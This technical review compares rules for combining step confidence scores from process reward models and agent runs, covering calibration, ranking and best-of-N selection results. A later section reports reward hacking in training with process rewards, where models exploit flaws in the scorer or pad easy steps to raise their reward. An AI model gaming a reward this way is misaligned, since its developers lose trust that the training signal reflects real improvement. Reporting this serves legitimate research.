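If the scores are accurate, the product ranks the runs correctly by reliability, and the minimum ranks them in reverse. No step in run C looks doubtful, but the run has only a 30% chance of success because any of its forty steps could fail. A reviewer who can check only one whole run should therefore choose run C.

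The minimum is more useful for choosing a single step to check. Making step 4 certain to be right would add 0.30 to run A's reliability, but even the best choice of step would add only 0.04 in run B and 0.01 in run C.

However, a small change in one step's confidence can reverse the order of runs A and B. If the confidence for step 4 were 0.57 instead of 0.60, the product for run A would drop to 0.433 and run B would come first. A difference of 0.02 between two products is too small to act on unless the step scores are very accurate.

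### One bad step

Changing step 4 of run A from 0.97 to 0.60 lowers the product by 38%, from 0.737 to 0.456. The same change in a forty-step run also lowers the product by 38%, from 0.296 to 0.183. The minimum drops to 0.60 in both cases. The mean falls by 0.037 in the ten-step run but by only 0.009 in the forty-step run, because the drop is averaged over more steps. The last-step score changes only if the lowered step is the last one.

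The differences are clearer when one step is almost certainly wrong. In the next table, one step has a score of 0.01 and every other step has 0.97.

| Rule | Ten steps | Forty steps |
|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.008 | 0.003 |
| Minimum | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Geometric mean | 0.61 | 0.87 |
| Mean | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| Last step, if it is a good one | 0.97 | 0.97 |

*Grounding the Score* (2026), a paper on checking solutions to problems that involve images, uses the geometric mean because it is sensitive to any low-scoring step. The geometric mean is more sensitive to such steps than the arithmetic mean, but it still gives 0.87 to a forty-step run with one step that is almost certainly wrong, which is far too high if a single wrong step ruins the run.

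If five steps of run A scored 0.60 instead of one, the minimum would still be 0.60, while the product would be 0.07.

### Length

If every step has a confidence of 0.97, going from ten steps to forty lowers the product from 0.74 to 0.30 and leaves the minimum, mean and last step unchanged. This drop is correct if every step is a new chance to fail, but misleading if the agent can repair most of its errors or the extra steps carry no risk.

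If an agent runs a harmless test and the scorer gives that step 0.97, the product falls by 3%, even though the test can't spoil the work. When each factor in the product stands for the probability that a step doesn't spoil the work, the test should score 1. Otherwise, an agent that skips its tests would look more reliable than one that runs them.

In *StrictPRMBench*, Zheng (2026) examined the same problem by deleting steps from written solutions. With the other scores fixed, deleting a step divides the product by that step's score, so the product rises whenever the score is below 1. The geometric mean rises only if the deleted score is below the geometric mean of the whole run. The minimum rises only if the deleted step was the single lowest. The table applies these rules to run A.

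| Rule | All ten steps | Without step 7 (0.97) | Without step 4 (0.60) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.456 | 0.470 | 0.760 |
| Minimum | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.97 |
| Mean | 0.933 | 0.929 | 0.97 |
| Geometric mean | 0.925 | 0.920 | 0.97 |
| Last step | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Deleting the doubtful step raises the score under every rule except the last-step rule, and only the product also rises when a good step is deleted. A scorer run on the shortened solution may give later steps lower scores because of the gap, which can cancel the gain. In Zheng's tests the gain was not always cancelled, and deletions changed which solution ranked first more often under the product than under the other rules.

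Run length can also make a product look more informative than it is. When Matsnev replaced an agent's confidences in ALFWorld with random numbers, their product separated successful runs from failed ones about as well as the real product did. The failed runs were longer, so almost any numbers below 1 would have produced a smaller product for them. A developer can check whether the scores themselves carry information by comparing the product with the number of steps alone.

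### Errors in the scores

A small error that affects every step in the same direction grows quickly under multiplication. If the true survival factor is 0.95 and a scorer reports 0.97, the product over thirty steps is 0.40 instead of 0.21. In general, if the scorer reports $c$ and the truth is $q$, the product is too high by a factor of

$$\left(\frac{c}{q}\right)^T$$

To keep the product of thirty step scores within 10% of its true value, the average score has to be within about 0.003 of the truth. Measuring a 5% error rate with a standard error of 0.003 takes about 5,300 independent labelled steps, and more if errors cluster within runs. The arithmetic mean is less sensitive to errors in the scores. If steps score 0.97 on average but are correct 95% of the time, the mean is off by only 0.02. But it is still 0.97 for thirty-step runs that succeed 21% of the time, so it can't be used as an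 estimate of the chance of success.

Random errors affect the rules differently. Suppose every step has a true factor of 0.95 and the scores vary around it with a standard deviation of 0.03. If the errors are independent, high and low errors largely cancel in the product. Over thirty steps, the product averages the correct value, 0.21, with a standard deviation of about 0.04. The standard deviation is 0.03 for the last score and 0.005 for the mean.

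The minimum is the score with the worst downward error. For thirty steps it averages 0.89, although no step has a true factor below 0.95. It falls further in longer runs, because more scores give more chances of a very low one. The table assumes normally distributed errors, and its last column averages the lowest fifth of the scores.

| Steps | Average minimum | Runs with a minimum below 0.90 | Average of the lowest fifth |
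|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.904 | 39% | 0.912 |
| 30 | 0.889 | 77% | 0.909 |
| 100 | 0.875 | 99% | 0.908 |

An alarm that goes off whenever a step scores below 0.90 would therefore flag 39% of the ten-step runs and nearly all of the hundred-step runs, though every step is equally good. This can be hard to notice in a test because longer runs do fail more often, so the minimum would seem to predict failure when it only reflects length.

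The product loses its advantage if the errors are not independent. A scorer may rate all thirty steps too high in one run and too low in another, by the same amount at each step. An error of 0.03 per step then raises the product from 0.21 to 0.55 or lowers it to 0.08. This is plausible when a single model scores every step using the same wrong interpretation of the task.

If only the order of the scores is reliable, the minimum and the last step have an advantage. Applying the same increasing function to every score, as many calibration methods do, can reverse the ranking of two runs under the product or the mean, but not under these two rules.

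### Splitting a step

Developers have some freedom in deciding what counts as a step. A log may record a file edit as one step, or as two steps: finding the line and changing it. If the whole edit has a 0.81 chance of being right, the two parts could each have a factor of 0.90. The choice of log format should not affect the run confidence.

For a short run with scores of 0.95, 0.81 and 0.95, splitting the middle step has these effects.

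| Rule | Three steps | Four steps |
|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.731 | 0.731 |
| Minimum | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Mean | 0.903 | 0.925 |
| Geometric mean | 0.901 | 0.925 |
| Last step | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Only the product stays the same no matter which step is split. Splitting the final step would change the last-step score. Dividing the same work into ever smaller steps can raise the minimum almost to 1. A run as reliable as run A, logged as a hundred equally risky steps, would have a minimum of 0.992.

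This advantage of the product depends on the scorer. An agent that states 0.90 for every action, large or small, would get 0.90 for an edit scored as one action but 0.81 for the same edit scored as two halves. A developer can test for this by scoring some actions both whole and in parts, then comparing each action's whole score with the product of its parts' scores.

Token probabilities averaged over an action fail this test because splitting the action changes the product. An action of 20 tokens, each with probability 0.98, scores 0.98. If it is split into two actions of ten tokens, each scores 0.98 and their product is 0.96. Averaging removes the effect of the number of tokens in an action, but multiplying the averages makes the result depend on the number of actions. Bouchard and Chauhan (2026), in *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, combined token-probability scores across an agent's turns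 by the mean, minimum, first or last value, and found that the choice strongly affected how well the scores predicted success.

### Averages between the extremes

The geometric mean and the product are two members of one family. Zheng writes it in terms of the logarithms of the step scores:

$$L_\alpha = \frac{1}{T^{\alpha}} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln c_t$$

At $\alpha = 0$ this ranks runs like the product, and at $\alpha = 1$ like the geometric mean. Values in between reduce the effect of length without removing it. Run C ranks last of the three runs when $\alpha$ is below 0.27 and first when it is above 0.32. A small change in $\alpha$ can therefore move a long run from last to first, so the value has to come from data on which runs succeeded. If all runs have the same length, $\alpha$ doesn't affect the ranking.

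If the factors are accurate, their geometric mean is the constant survival factor that would give the same reliability over the same number of steps. It is suitable for comparing the per-step reliability of agents whose runs differ in length. Raising it to the power $T$ gives the product again, which is the chance that the whole run succeeds.

The geometric mean is also very sensitive to how the software treats zeros. One score of exactly 0 makes both the product and the geometric mean 0, so programs usually replace the zero with a small positive number. In a forty-step run with the other scores at 0.97, replacing the zero with 0.01 gives a geometric mean of 0.87. Replacing it with $10^{-30}$, the limit Zheng uses, gives 0.17.

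Papers sometimes use the name "product" for the geometric mean. Matsnev's formula for the product includes the power $1/T$, which makes it a geometric mean, but the results fit a plain product better. With random numbers as step confidences, the calibration error on ALFWorld was 0.565 for an agent that succeeded in 57.5% of its tasks, so most of the scores must have been close to 0. The geometric mean of random numbers between 0 and 1 is around 0.4 in all but short runs, which would give an error of roughly 0.2.

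**Averages of selected steps.** *GRUET* (2026) averages only part of a run, such as its most uncertain turns or those near the beginning or end. In the runs that led to this idea, failed attempts at programming tasks tended to show more uncertainty in the first tenth and the last quarter. The average of the most uncertain turns falls between the minimum and the mean. For run A, the lowest fifth of the scores consists of 0.60 and 0.97, which average 0.785. As the earlier table showed, noise in long runs affects such an average much less than it affects the minimum, but the average still isn't the chance that the run succeeds.

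**Weighted averages** suit noisy forecasts. The latest forecast has the most information, but an earlier one may have a smaller error, and averaging them can reduce the error. If ten readings of an unchanged quantity have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.10, their average has a standard deviation of 0.03. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, as they might when the same model produces every reading, the standard deviation falls only to 0.07.

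The chance of success changes during a run, so recent forecasts should get more weight. *AdaRubric* (2026), a system that rates agents' steps from 1 to 5 on qualities such as the accuracy of tool use, gives step $k$ a weight that grows exponentially towards the end of the run. With its rate $\lambda$ set to 2, the last step counts about seven times as much as the first. With these weights, the six forecasts from the beginning of this section average 0.70, compared with 0.60 for the plain mean and 0.90 for the last forecast. If the last forecast is accurate, even this weighted average gives too much weight to old information.

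*AdaRubric* also multiplies each rating by the evaluator's confidence in it, and argues that this is the most precise unbiased way to combine the ratings under certain assumptions about noise. But its published formula divides only by the sum of the recency weights. Two equally weighted steps, both rated 4, with confidences of 1 and 0.2, would get 2.4 instead of 4. Multiplying each recency weight by its step's confidence before summing would fix this.

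The paper recommends the minimum for safety-critical tasks in which any failed step is disqualifying. This makes sense for its ratings, because a minimum of 3 means the evaluator rated every step at least 3. For probabilities, the same requirement is a reason to multiply, because every step's risk adds to the risk that the run fails.

The **plain mean** is right when steps are separate pieces of work and an error affects only the step in which it occurs. If run C entered forty unrelated records into a database, each with a 0.97 chance of being correct, the expected number of correct records would be 38.8, even if the errors were linked. *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (2025) also treats the mean as a measure of overall quality. A developer who wants to know whether all forty records are correct still needs the product or a direct estimate for the whole run.

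### Conditions for each rule

The minimum is only an upper bound on the run's reliability, so the table lists it mainly for finding a weak step.

| Rule | Right when | Question it answers | Sign that it is failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | Scores are accurate survival factors and one wrong step ruins the run | What is the probability that the run succeeds? | Number of steps alone predicts success as well, or runs succeed far more or less often than the product implies |
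| Minimum | Scores are comparable across steps and one weak step stands out | Which step should someone check first? | It falls with length when the steps are equally good, or rises when the log uses smaller steps |
| Mean | Each error costs only its own step, or the scores are equally good readings of one unchanged quantity | What is the average quality of the steps? | Runs with one fatal error score almost as high as successful runs |
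| Geometric mean | Scores are factors and the comparison should ignore length | Which run was more reliable per step? | Long runs fail more often than short ones with the same score |
| Last step | The final score is an accurate forecast based on the whole run | What is the probability of success, given everything so far? | Failed runs end with high confidence, or the score reflects only an easy final action |
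| Weighted average | Scores are noisy forecasts with partly independent errors | What is the best estimate from several readings? | The last forecast alone predicts success better |
| Average of the lowest scores | Several weak steps matter and single scores are noisy | Which runs should someone review first? | One fatal step disappears among ordinary scores in long runs |

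## What scoring written solutions shows

Most published comparisons of the rules come from mathematics, where a language model writes out a solution and a process reward model scores each step. Researchers usually test the scores by *best-of-N selection*. They sample N solutions to one problem, combine each solution's step scores into one number with a rule such as the product or the minimum, and check the final answer of the solution with the highest number.

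A variant called weighted voting adds up the scores of all solutions that reach the same answer and picks the answer with the highest total. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example about a robot that travels 1 kilometre in 2.5 hours and takes 90 seconds to cross a hallway. Of the sampled solutions, 139 gave the hallway's length as 36 metres and 99 gave the correct length, 10 metres, so a simple majority vote would have chosen the wrong answer. Weighted voting chose 10 metres, because the scores for that answer added up to 23.7, compared with 11.3 for 36 metres.

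Best-of-N selection tests how well a score ranks solutions to the same problem, not whether the score is calibrated. It therefore doesn't measure whether the score is higher on easy problems than on hard ones, as confidence in a run must be.

### Early comparisons

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman et al., 2023) found that the product and the minimum performed about equally well, according to Sun and colleagues, who then compared seven such rules. They trained reward models on the easier levels of MATH, a set of competition problems, and used the models to choose among solutions to 500 problems from all levels.

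Besides the product, minimum, maximum, mean and last step, the paper tests two averages based on odds. A score $c$ has odds of $c/(1-c)$, which is about 32 for a score of 0.97 and 999 for a score of 0.999. One nearly certain step can therefore dominate an average of odds. Averaging the logarithms of the odds avoids this, but it still gives run A a score of 0.96 despite its doubtful step.

The product worked well in weighted voting, and the minimum worked well in best-of-N selection. The product may have worked well in voting because it gives much less weight to solutions with several doubtful steps. In the robot example, suppose each of the 139 wrong solutions had two steps at 0.5, each of the 99 right ones had one step at 0.7, and all other steps scored 1. With the minimum, the wrong answer would win by 69.5 to 69.3. With the product, its total would fall to 34.8, and the right answer would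 win with 69.3.

The last-step rule did poorly for reward models trained on human labels for each step, but much better for models trained on automatic labels derived from final answers or on a mixture of human step labels and final-answer labels. In a separate test on balanced sets, the model trained on human step labels classified 80.4% of steps correctly but only 63.5% of whole solutions. Adding final-answer labels to its training raised its accuracy on whole solutions to 74.4% and left its accuracy on steps almost unchanged.

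### Labels from people, judges and rollouts

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues examined the effect of labels more closely by training process reward models on labels from people, from a language model acting as a judge, and from *rollouts*, the repeated completions used in Monte Carlo estimation.

They tested the models on best-of-8 selection, averaged over seven benchmarks, and on ProcessBench, where a model has to find the first wrong step in a solution or recognise that there is none. The ProcessBench F1 score combines accuracy on solutions with errors and accuracy on solutions without them.

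| Source of labels | Training samples | Best-of-8 accuracy (%) | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 860,000 | 65.9 | 40.1 |
| Language model as judge | 860,000 | 65.3 | 46.5 |
| People | 264,000 | 64.9 | 56.5 |

The two tests rank the labels in opposite orders. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to solutions that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning, which became more common as problems got harder. Best-of-8 selection counts such a solution as a success, so a model that correctly gives the faulty step a low score can end up with lower accuracy on that test.

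A comparison of two models built on the same base model supports this explanation. On ProcessBench solutions with a right answer but a wrong step, the model trained on rollout labels from the public Math-Shepherd dataset found the wrong step 3.8% of the time, compared with 38.2% for the model trained on human labels. A developer who needs every step to be correct could therefore choose the wrong scorer by relying on best-of-N results.

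Models trained on rollout labels learn to score each step by predicting whether the final answer will be correct, so Zhang and colleagues expected the last step's score to work best for these models. They report that it clearly beat the product and the minimum for several of them, but that the product and the minimum clearly beat it for models trained on labels from people or a judge. Their detailed results are less consistent. The next table gives best-of-8 accuracy in percent, averaged over the seven benchmarks, for solutions written by a 7B and a 72B version of Qwen2.5-Math.

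| Scorer | Labels | 7B: last | 7B: product | 7B: minimum | 72B: last | 72B: product | 72B: minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Math-Shepherd | Rollouts | 65.4 | 64.3 | 64.9 | 69.3 | 69.5 | 69.4 |
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | Rollouts | 64.1 | 64.2 | 64.5 | 68.0 | 68.1 | 68.0 |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Mistral-8B | Rollouts | 63.9 | 64.2 | 63.4 | 66.6 | 69.4 | 67.5 |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B | Rollouts | 63.1 | 64.9 | 63.5 | 67.5 | 69.3 | 67.8 |
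| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | People | 64.7 | 64.9 | 65.6 | 68.6 | 69.4 | 69.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Rollouts and judge agree | 66.1 | 67.6 | 67.1 | 69.5 | 69.9 | 69.7 |
| EurusPRM-Stage2 | Final answers | 58.9 | 62.0 | 63.0 | 68.0 | 67.7 | 69.6 |

Of the four scorers trained on rollout labels, only the first did best with the last score, and only on solutions from the 7B model. Both scorers whose labels came wholly or partly from people or a judge did worst with the last score, though often by less than one point.

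The average across benchmarks obscures a large difference between scoring methods on MMLU STEM, which consists of multiple-choice questions. For RLHFlow-PRM-Mistral-8B on solutions from the 72B model, accuracy on this benchmark was 67.1% with the last score and 83.4% with the product. The final step of a multiple-choice solution may contain little more than a letter, which would make it a poor summary of the reasoning. Without MMLU STEM, the last score ranks first for three of the four rollout-trained scorers on 7B solutions and for two of them on 72B solutions.

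On the 5,000 test problems of MATH, the last score beat the product by 1.2 points, or about 60 problems, when the first scorer in the table was used to choose among solutions from the 7B model. Chance could easily produce a gap that large only if exactly one of the two rules was right on 900 or more problems. With RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B, the product beat the last score by 1.6 points. On solutions from the 72B model, the last score again won with the first scorer and the product with RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B, each by 1.1 points. These differences are probably real, and the two scorers were trained on the same kind of label, so a developer can't choose between the last score and the product from the label type alone.

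EurusPRM-Stage2 also did better with the minimum than with the product, by more than chance would explain. On MATH solutions from the 72B model, its accuracy was 88.6% with the minimum and 85.1% with the product. This scorer derives its step scores from a model trained only on whether whole solutions were right.

For some scorers, choosing between the minimum and the last score can make little difference. Zhang and colleagues found that four scorers, including Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B, gave the final step the lowest score in more than 40% of solutions, so both rules produce the same number for those solutions.

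The quality of the scorer mattered more than the rule for combining step scores. Majority voting, which uses no step scores, reached 66.2% on the 7B solutions. Only five of the 33 combinations of eleven scorers and three rules did better, and each of the five used one of the two scorers that Zhang and colleagues trained on solutions where rollouts and a judge agreed on the location of the first error.

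Combining step scores also had little advantage over scoring the whole solution directly. A 72B reward model that gives one score per solution reached 68.9% on the 7B solutions, compared with 69.3% for the best process reward model using the product of step scores. On the 72B solutions, the whole-solution reward model was slightly ahead, 70.8% to 70.7%.

### Later comparisons

*The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* describes a scorer that reads each solution forwards and backwards, so that later steps can reveal an earlier error. The researchers trained it on rollout labels and tested it on 2,900 questions with 128 sampled solutions each. They varied the model that wrote the solutions, the scorer's underlying model and the training loss, and averaged accuracy over selections from 8 to 128 solutions.

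| Rule | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Mean | 47.45 |
| Minimum | 47.34 |
| Product | 47.01 |
| Maximum | 45.88 |

The researchers kept the minimum because one error invalidates a proof and because earlier work had used it. The mean's lead of 0.11 points is too small to count against that choice. The product trailed the minimum more consistently, in eight of the nine pairings of solution writer and scorer, but all nine used the same questions, so they are not independent tests. The comparison omits the last step's score, which would have been the natural choice for rollout labels.

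Even the maximum, which ignores every doubtful step, was less than 1.6 points behind the mean. The maximum was also the best rule for solutions from one of the three writers when the smallest scorer was used. By contrast, adding the backward reading raised the minimum rule's accuracy by an average of 3.8 points.

Sampling more solutions sometimes made the selected answer worse. When the smallest scorer read solutions only forwards, accuracy on one set of school mathematics problems fell from 43.6% with 8 solutions to 29.5% with 128. A larger sample contains more wrong solutions that the scorer overrates, and their high scores make them more likely to be selected.

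The same effect inflates the score of the highest-scoring solution. Suppose the solutions are equally good and their scores have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.05. The highest of 8 scores is then too high by 0.07 on average, and the highest of 128 by 0.13. Anyone who uses the highest score as a run confidence has to correct for this, even if the scorer is calibrated on solutions chosen at random.

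Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, trained a scorer without human labels or known final answers. They used the probabilities that a language model assigned to a plus or a minus sign after each step to judge where the first error was likely to be. Their scorer then learned step scores $c_t$ with

$$\Pr(\text{first error at step } j) = (1-c_j)\prod_{t<j} c_t$$

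and the probability of no error equal to the product of all the scores. With scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the first error is at step 1, 2 or 3 with probability 0.10, 0.18 or 0.36, and there is no error with probability 0.36. These scores are survival factors by construction, so theory favours the product. Yet the last score did marginally better in selecting solutions.

One reason could be that the product estimates whether every step is right, while the test checks only the answer. The last score can also reflect an earlier error, because the scorer has read the whole solution by then. But a marginal difference in one experiment is weak evidence for either explanation.

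Gadetsky and colleagues also give an idea of how large chance differences are. They compared ten scorers in best-of-8 selection on three benchmarks, with three random seeds. The ten scorers' averages were all between 60.0% and 60.8%. If the benchmarks vary independently, the reported spreads imply that a scorer's average across the three benchmarks varies by about 0.3 to 0.8 points from seed to seed. Two rules applied to the same solutions share some of this variation, so the difference between them can be less noisy. Still, the gaps of a few tenths of a point that are common in these comparisons don't justify choosing a rule without repeated runs.

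*Grounding the Score* shows how the choice of rule can depend on other parts of a scorer. Its program compares a solution's claims about an image with facts that a separate model extracts from the image. If they conflict, the program moves the scores of all steps that depend on the image towards neutral. These changes often leave the minimum unchanged, because it depends only on the lowest score. The researchers chose the geometric mean because every change affects it.

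Moving scores towards neutral can also hide an error, because it raises the low score of a step that is probably wrong. After conversion to a scale from 0 to 1, neutral is 0.5. Suppose nine steps that don't use the image score 0.95 and one step that uses it scores 0.05. The geometric mean is 0.71. If the program rates the reading of the image as unreliable and moves the low score nine tenths of the way to neutral, the geometric mean rises to 0.88.

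### The rule as a training signal

A developer can also use a combining rule during training. Suppose a model states a confidence for each claim in its answer, but the developer can check only whether the whole answer is right. The developer can combine the claim confidences into one number $S$ and use the Brier score, $(S-Y)^2$, as the penalty, where $Y$ is 1 if every claim is right and 0 otherwise. This rewards an accurate $S$, but many sets of claim confidences produce the same $S$.

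If $S$ is the product, the penalty changes with each claim's confidence $c_t$ at the rate

$$\frac{\partial (S-Y)^2}{\partial c_t} = 2\,(S-Y)\,\frac{S}{c_t}$$

Confidence therefore falls for every claim in a wrong answer, including the correct ones, and rises for every claim in a right answer. If $S$ is the minimum, only the lowest confidence changes, whether or not it belongs to the wrong claim.

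Suppose a model writes answers with ten claims each. Half of its answers are entirely right, and in the other half six of the ten claims are right, so 80% of all claims are right. The model has no information that separates right answers or claims from wrong ones, so accurate claim confidences would all be 0.80. Their product is 0.11, far below the 50% of answers that are entirely right. Training on the product raises the confidences until their product is 0.50.

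| Training target | Confidence in each claim | Share of claims right | Combined confidence | Share of answers right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each claim separately | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.11 (product) | 0.50 |
| Product | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Minimum | 0.50 for one claim, anything from 0.50 to 1 for the rest | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Product training gives 0.93, the typical survival factor, which is the right number to multiply. It is too high as a confidence in a single claim because the wrong claims are concentrated in half of the answers. A reader who used it to decide which claims to check would trust all ten too much.

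Minimum training gives one claim much too little confidence and may leave the other nine with too much. If those nine stay at 1, the average error in a claim's confidence is 0.21, compared with 0.13 after product training. With either rule, a well-calibrated combined confidence is no evidence that the confidences in individual claims are calibrated. Correcting the individual confidences requires labels for at least some of the claims.

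The minimum is also used in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards for its own attempts. The standard method adds up the rewards for later steps. With process reward scores, a solution with five steps at 0.9 and one at 0.1 would get 4.6, while a sound solution with four steps at 0.95 would get only 3.8. A model could then learn to add easy steps instead of avoiding mistakes. In *Stop Summation* (2025), Cheng and colleagues proposed using the lowest step score instead. The two solutions then get 0.1 and 0.95, and adding easy steps doesn't raise the reward.

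Gadetsky and colleagues used this method, called PURE, to train models on mathematics problems. PURE calculates an approximate minimum of the step scores and uses it to adjust the tokens the model wrote. A model can still learn to exploit flaws in the scorer instead of reasoning better, which researchers call reward hacking. Cheng and colleagues considered this inevitable with process rewards alone and recommended also checking final answers for part of the training data.

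Gadetsky and colleagues trained a second scorer on the same solutions but with human labels. When this scorer supplied the only reward for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, training collapsed in fewer than 50 iterations. With the scorer trained without labels, the same model completed training with no sign of reward hacking. It averaged 54.3% on three benchmarks, compared with 52.6% for training on checked final answers. The smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 47.3% with the scorer trained without labels and 43.2% with checked final answers.

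However, the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B eventually exploited both scorers, so using the minimum does not prevent reward hacking by itself. All the training with process rewards in these experiments used the same approximate minimum, so the results don't show that it produces larger gains than the sum or the product would.

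## What comparisons on agent runs show

Agent runs are a harder test of the rules than best-of-N selection, because the scores have to be comparable across tasks, and because runs on one benchmark can take ten steps or fifty. Four studies from 2026 apply several fixed rules to the same agent runs.

| Study | Tasks | Models | Runs | Step score | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | ALFWorld, WebShop | One, not named | 140 per agent and benchmark | Stated confidence | Last, mean, minimum |
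| Matsnev | ALFWorld, WebShop, REAL | GPT-5.1 in the main comparison | 100 per agent and benchmark | Stated confidence | Last, mean, minimum, "product" |
| Bouchard and Chauhan | BFCL-v4, three parts of τ²-bench | Five | 50 to 200 per model and dataset | Token probabilities | First, last, mean, minimum, weighted averages |
| *GRUET* | SWE-bench Verified and Lite, three InterCode sets | Nine | 200 to 1,034 per model and benchmark | Disagreement between resampled reasoning | First, last, mean of all turns, means of selected turns |

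In this table, "Zhang and colleagues" refers to the group whose agent produced the bowl run, not the group that compared process reward models. REAL consists of copies of 11 real websites. BFCL-v4 tests whether a model calls software tools correctly over several turns. In τ²-bench, the agent handles requests from a simulated customer of a shop, an airline or a telecom company. InterCode contains short programming, database and command-line tasks.

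### Calibration

Zhang and colleagues compared a plain agent, ReAct, with three versions of their own. One version keeps its earlier confidences and doubts in its context, one reconsiders low-confidence actions, and one does both. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) for each rule.

| Agent | ALFWorld: last | ALFWorld: mean | ALFWorld: minimum | WebShop: last | WebShop: mean | WebShop: minimum |
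|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.306 | 0.286 | 0.255 | 0.335 | 0.342 | 0.329 |
| With memory | 0.109 | 0.160 | 0.104 | 0.185 | 0.221 | 0.138 |
| With reconsideration | 0.205 | 0.207 | 0.131 | 0.209 | 0.242 | 0.262 |
| With both | 0.174 | 0.162 | 0.093 | 0.188 | 0.215 | 0.210 |

The minimum has the lowest error in every ALFWorld row but in only two of the four WebShop rows. With three other baseline agents included, it has the lowest error in 9 of 14 comparisons.

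The minimum can never be higher than the mean or the last score, so it reduces an overconfident agent's expected calibration error (ECE) even if the scores contain no information. Suppose an agent succeeds in 60% of its ten-step runs and states random confidences between 0.80 and 1.00. None of the three rules can distinguish its successful runs from its failed ones. The last score and the mean both average 0.90, so their ECE is 0.30, while the minimum averages 0.82, so its ECE is 0.22. A lower ECE for the minimum therefore doesn't show that runs fail at their least confident step.

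If an agent is overconfident in every bin, its ECE is its average score minus its success rate, so the difference in ECE between two rules is the difference between their average scores. For the plain agent on ALFWorld, the minimum has an ECE 0.051 lower than the last score. A developer could get the same improvement by subtracting 0.051 from every last-step score, provided the bins stayed overconfident, and this would not change the ranking of the runs.

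The plain agent's error on ALFWorld was 0.255 under the minimum, lower than under the product or the average. This error shows that the agent's stated confidences were too high, but without labels for individual steps it can't show where a run went wrong. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless interpret it as confirmation that agents often fail to notice mistakes that snowball.

The minimum, the last step and the mean all had worse (higher) Brier scores than a constant confidence equal to the agent's overall success rate would have had. The plain agent succeeded in 63.6% of its ALFWorld runs, so giving every run a confidence of 0.636 would score 0.231. The minimum scored 0.236, the last step 0.258 and the mean 0.272. On WebShop, a constant equal to the success rate there would score 0.207, and the three rules scored between 0.288 and 0.305.

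The comparison leaves out the product, although the paper's recursion for the validity of a run multiplies the step confidences. On ALFWorld, the product would probably have given successful runs far too low a confidence. The plain agent averaged 16.2 steps on tasks that both it and the version with memory and reconsideration solved, and sixteen steps with a confidence of 0.90 each have a product of 0.19.

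Matsnev measured the product of the step confidences on ALFWorld and found an ECE of 0.378 for the plain agent and 0.441 for an agent that kept its earlier confidences in view. On WebShop, the ECEs were 0.171 and 0.317. The last-step confidences were too high on every benchmark Matsnev tested, including two versions with deliberately vague instructions, and their ECE ranged from 0.24 to 0.66.

Scores based on token probabilities have a different calibration problem. Bouchard and Chauhan took the geometric mean of the token probabilities in each action, then averaged the results over the run. Across 20 combinations of model and dataset, the ECE of this score ranges from 0.15 to 0.89, but adding each ECE to the corresponding success rate gives between 0.85 and 0.98 in every case. This is what would happen if the scores were always around 0.95, whether the agent succeeded in 5% of its tasks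 or 80%. The differences in ECE would then almost entirely reflect how often the agent succeeded, rather than differences in the scores.

The geometric mean normalises an action's score for length. Without it, the score is the probability of the whole action, which shrinks with each token. If each token has a probability of 0.98, an action of 20 tokens scores 0.67 and a message of 200 tokens scores 0.02. *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* reports that action probabilities without this normalisation fell to near zero and were almost useless.

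Unnormalised probabilities can still look better calibrated. In Bouchard and Chauhan's results, the average ECE over the 20 combinations is 0.25 without normalisation and 0.51 with it. The average AUROC is 0.51 without normalisation and 0.48 with it, so neither version separates successes from failures. Scores near zero produce a low ECE when an agent usually fails. For example, if an agent succeeds in 5% of its runs and every run scores close to zero, the ECE is about 0.05.

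### Ranking

The rules rank differently by AUROC than by ECE. The next table compares the results of the four studies. The figures for Matsnev and for Zhang and colleagues are for the plain agent. Those for Bouchard and Chauhan are averages over five models and the three customer-service datasets, using the normalised token probabilities. Those for *GRUET* are averages over two model families and five benchmarks. A dash means there is no figure to compare.

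| Rule | Zhang and colleagues, ALFWorld | Zhang and colleagues, WebShop | Matsnev, ALFWorld | Bouchard and Chauhan | *GRUET* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last step | 0.91 | 0.86 | – | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| Mean | 0.78 | 0.76 | – | 0.43 | 0.76 |
| Minimum | 0.67 | 0.61 | – | 0.50 | – |
| Product | – | – | 0.91 | – | – |
| First step | – | – | – | 0.53 | 0.66 |
| Mean of the most uncertain quarter | – | – | – | – | 0.75 |
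| Number of steps alone | – | – | 0.96 | 0.66 | – |

In the experiments of Zhang and colleagues, the last step's confidence ranked runs best, the mean came second and the minimum came last, for all seven agents on both benchmarks. The minimum ranked worst even though it usually had the lowest ECE on the same runs. The paper gives no confidence intervals, but with 89 successes and 51 failures on ALFWorld, the standard errors are roughly 0.02 for the last step and 0.05 for the minimum, so chance is very unlikely to explain a gap of 0.25.

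The minimum did badly even though failed runs usually have more steps than successful ones, and so more chances of a low score. This may be because an agent searching an unfamiliar room will often have a doubtful step even when it succeeds. In the bowl run, for example, the lowest confidence, 0.80, came from a detour to the shelves that did no harm. The agents also tended to state a few round values, such as 0.80, 0.85 and 0.90, so many runs may share the same minimum.

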